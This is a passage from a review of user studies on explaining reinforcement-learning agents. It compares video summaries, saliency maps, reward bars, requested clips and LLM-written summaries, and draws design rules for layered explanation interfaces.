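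In the second experiment, 13 graduate students studied a faulty agent. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen, and then it tried to crash into other cars. Participants watched two clips of the fault, guessed what triggered it and tried to check their guesses. Eight could request clips, and five could page through 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

| | Requested clips (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (5 people) |
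|---|---|---|
| Average score for the first guesses (out of 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for the final answer (out of 3) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| People who named the exact trigger at the end | 4 | 1 |
| People who revised their guesses | 6 | 1 |

These groups are very small, and the scoring exaggerates the contrast. A list of guesses that included the right one earned 2 points, but the final answer had to be a single guess and could earn only 0, 1 or 3. Anyone who started with 2 points therefore had to gain or lose points.

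The participants' behavior is more convincing evidence than their scores. Three of the five people with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips identified the correct trigger at first, then replaced it with a vaguer one. Some said they could not find the clips they needed to test their ideas. One said, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence". To refute a guess, a person needs to see a case in which it would fail, and a fixed summary may not include one.

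Requests can retrieve only what is in the recording, somebody has to define labels such as "behind", and viewers must already have a question in mind. A summary is therefore the more natural starting point, with requests available afterwards, but Amitai and colleagues did not test that sequence.

### Show the overview by default and the detail on request

There is decent evidence that too much detail at once burdens people. In Anderson's strategy game, people who had both saliency maps and reward bars ran out of time more often than the other groups combined. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) reports a similar problem in Overcooked, a game in which a person and an agent cook together. The agent chose among 12 subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and the program announced its choice.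 Constant announcements overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the researchers limited them to key moments, such as when the player was blocking the agent's way, with at least six seconds between messages.

Even these limited messages did not clearly help. Thirty-eight people played four 80-second rounds with text messages, spoken messages or none. The group without messages averaged 125 points and the groups with messages 114, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). People who heard the messages improved fastest from round to round, but that difference was not significant either. The study was too small to detect medium-sized effects. Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until later rounds.

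People playing a game or supervising an agent have no time to study a saliency map, though they could do so afterwards. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) looks at operators who can stop an agent when they expect it to act badly. It argues that explaining each state in real time may not be feasible there, and uses summaries of the whole policy instead. This is a sensible reason to put the overview first, though it is an argument rather than a test result.

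Another risk of hiding the detail until someone asks is that people won't ask. A study that tested redrawn Ms. Pac-Man pictures had a rule for excluding anyone who never looked at them, so the researchers apparently expected some paid participants to ignore a feature meant to help them earn a bonus. Viewers of a convincing summary might be especially unlikely to look further, if Amir and Amir are right that short summaries make people think they have seen enough.

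There is also no good evidence about what explanations on request add to a summary. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) covers both summaries and answers to users' queries, for teams of agents. The summaries helped people answer questions about how the agents coordinated their tasks. But the researchers tested summaries and answers in separate studies, with 20 and 21 participants, so the results don't show whether people gain from having both.

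Under this rule, the argument against showing everything at once is much stronger than the argument for any particular way of holding back detail.

### Use still pictures for local detail

In his later experiments, Huber put reward bars and redrawn pictures on still images. Viewers saw one of five states at a time and switched between them with buttons. He showed only one redrawn version of each state to limit mental load. He recommends that future systems put local explanations on still images, and concludes that interactive presentation works better than video.

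That conclusion comes from comparing separate experiments, which differed in the type of explanation as well as the format. The rule is plausible for anything that viewers have to read closely, but no experiment has tested it directly for saliency maps.

Layered explanations shouldn't rule out video. In a doctoral thesis, Towers developed three video-based explanations that show how an Atari agent's current move leads to later rewards. In user surveys, people preferred these explanations to the baseline methods, and the explanations were more effective. Video shows what happens next, which a still leaves out. The illustrated interface keeps the play around each decision by showing the clip first and freezing it only when the viewer asks for detail.

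### Put the map's meaning into words

A saliency map comes with no written explanation, so viewers have to interpret it themselves and often get it wrong. Huber and colleagues wanted to add text to guide them, as Rabold and colleagues had done with LIME, another method that marks the important parts of an input. Nobody seems to have tested such text alongside an agent's saliency map, so the evidence comes from other kinds of written explanation.

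In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), extra models learn during training how each source of reward influences the agent in different places, and the program turns this into sentences. People who read the sentences predicted the agent's behaviour better than people who saw standard explanations, which included a heat map of the values the agent had learned for each position and the average Q-values of two paths, such as 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. Such a pair of numbers is hard to use. But the sentences also contained information that the numbers and the heat map lacked, so that information, rather than the wording, may be what helped.

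Language models can write the whole overview. The system in *From Actions to Words* turns 50 recorded games into text that describes what the agent could see and what it did at each step, then prompts GPT-4 Turbo to summarize the agent's behaviour. It generates several summaries and keeps one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual. If the text is too long for the model, the system summarizes it in parts and then summarizes those summaries.

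To check the results, graduate students who had trained agents watched two minutes of each agent and wrote their own summaries. On average, the generated summaries covered 84% of the students' points. The students supported 84% of the generated points, counting partial matches as half. They all rejected one claim, that an agent in a maze of walls often checked for walls in its path. Some unsupported points may have been true, since the model had text from many more games than the students watched.

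Another 192 people compared the written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of agents that had to find a key and unlock a door, and 75.5% preferred the written summaries. They also had to match a summary to the right agent, choosing from three short videos, and did not do significantly better with either kind of summary.

One participant praised the written summary for explaining why the agent turned seemingly random corners. The language model that wrote it was given descriptions of what the agent saw and did, along with the rewards, but no Q-values or other data from inside the network. Any reason in the summary was therefore a guess from behaviour, which viewers could have made from the clips themselves, and the fluent wording probably made it sound better founded than it was.

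This danger is worse for saliency maps, because people already tend to guess at the agent's reasons when they look at them. It is safer for the text to report only what the program has computed. In the illustration, the sentence about the ghost could read, "Without this ghost, the agent would still go left." This is less informative than "The agent is luring the ghost towards the power pill", but it can't be a misreading of the map, because it doesn't come from the map.

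### Match the layer to the question

In *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson compared ways of explaining Ms. Pac-Man agents. The 232 participants saw a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV style video, an explanation built from data about the agent's play, or both. They predicted the agents' next moves, picked out the regions that mattered to the agents, identified risks and judged the agents' overall ability. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers than the videos, though which explanation helped more depended on the context. Pierson, Arendt and colleagues (2024) published the study in a journal as *Comparing explanations in RL*.

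The result is a reason to reconsider the usual practice of starting with video, since it comes from the same game and nearly the same summary method as the 2021 study. The first layer of an interface might work better if the clips came with simple statistics, such as how often the agent eats a power pill or gets caught.

Taken with the earlier experiments, it suggests offering different layers for different questions.

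| The viewer's question | What to show | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent want? | Well-chosen clips, then reward bars | Good, although the bars come close to displaying the answer |
| What does it rely on? | A saliency map, then a test that changes the highlighted object | Maps exposed the Breakout agent that read hint pixels; no user study has tested the two steps together |
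| When does a fault occur? | Clips that the viewer requests | One study with 13 people |
| Which of two agents is better? | Both agents in situations where they differ | Good for well-chosen clips, and one study supports side-by-side contrasts |

The last question needs a different choice of states, because HIGHLIGHTS picks clips for each agent separately. A viewer may have to compare a clip of one agent narrowly escaping with a clip of another hunting ghosts. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) showed two versions of an agent side by side on the same board. Participants corrected an agent's moves in a grid with coloured balls and lava. The program then switched to whichever of its ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections, and participants judged whether the new version was better. Some saw both versions on the board they had just corrected, some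 on a random board, and some on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration.

People who saw the board with the largest difference were significantly better at telling whether the update had helped. The gain was clearest when the update had made the agent worse, because people tend to assume that their feedback improves things. However, the program has to calculate both versions' scores to find that board, so it could just report which version scores higher. The demonstration is more useful when the viewer cares about something the score leaves out.

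Local explanations have not reliably helped people choose between agents. Huber suggests this is partly because viewers need to know which strategy scores higher in the game, as well as what each agent is trying to do. People often assume that a Ms. Pac-Man agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts. A line with each agent's average score would correct that assumption, which another heat map won't do.

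### Measure performance as well as satisfaction

People rated the written summaries in *From Actions to Words* higher than the videos on all eight measures of quality, but the summaries did not make them significantly better at recognizing agents. For one of the three agents, readers were significantly more confident in their choice (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate. Measuring only preference would have made the written summaries look far superior. Pierson likewise found that people's trust in their assessments did not directly correspond to how well they performed, and advises researchers to measure trust and performance separately.

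Huber partly attributes the weak satisfaction ratings in his three experiments to each participant seeing only one kind of explanation. He reasons that people without reward bars or redrawn pictures didn't know what they were missing, while people who had them could concentrate on the flaws. He suggests letting the same people try several kinds. Seeing only one kind can't fully explain low ratings, though, because people in the driving experiment with alternative paths tried all the versions, and more than half ranked the most effective one last.

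Satisfaction is still worth measuring in a layered interface because people can choose which layers to open. In most of these experiments, the local explanation was on the screen whether or not people liked it. When the explanation sits behind a button, people who find it confusing will stop pressing the button and won't benefit from it, even if it improved answers in an experiment. An evaluation therefore also has to record which layers people open and whether they return to them.
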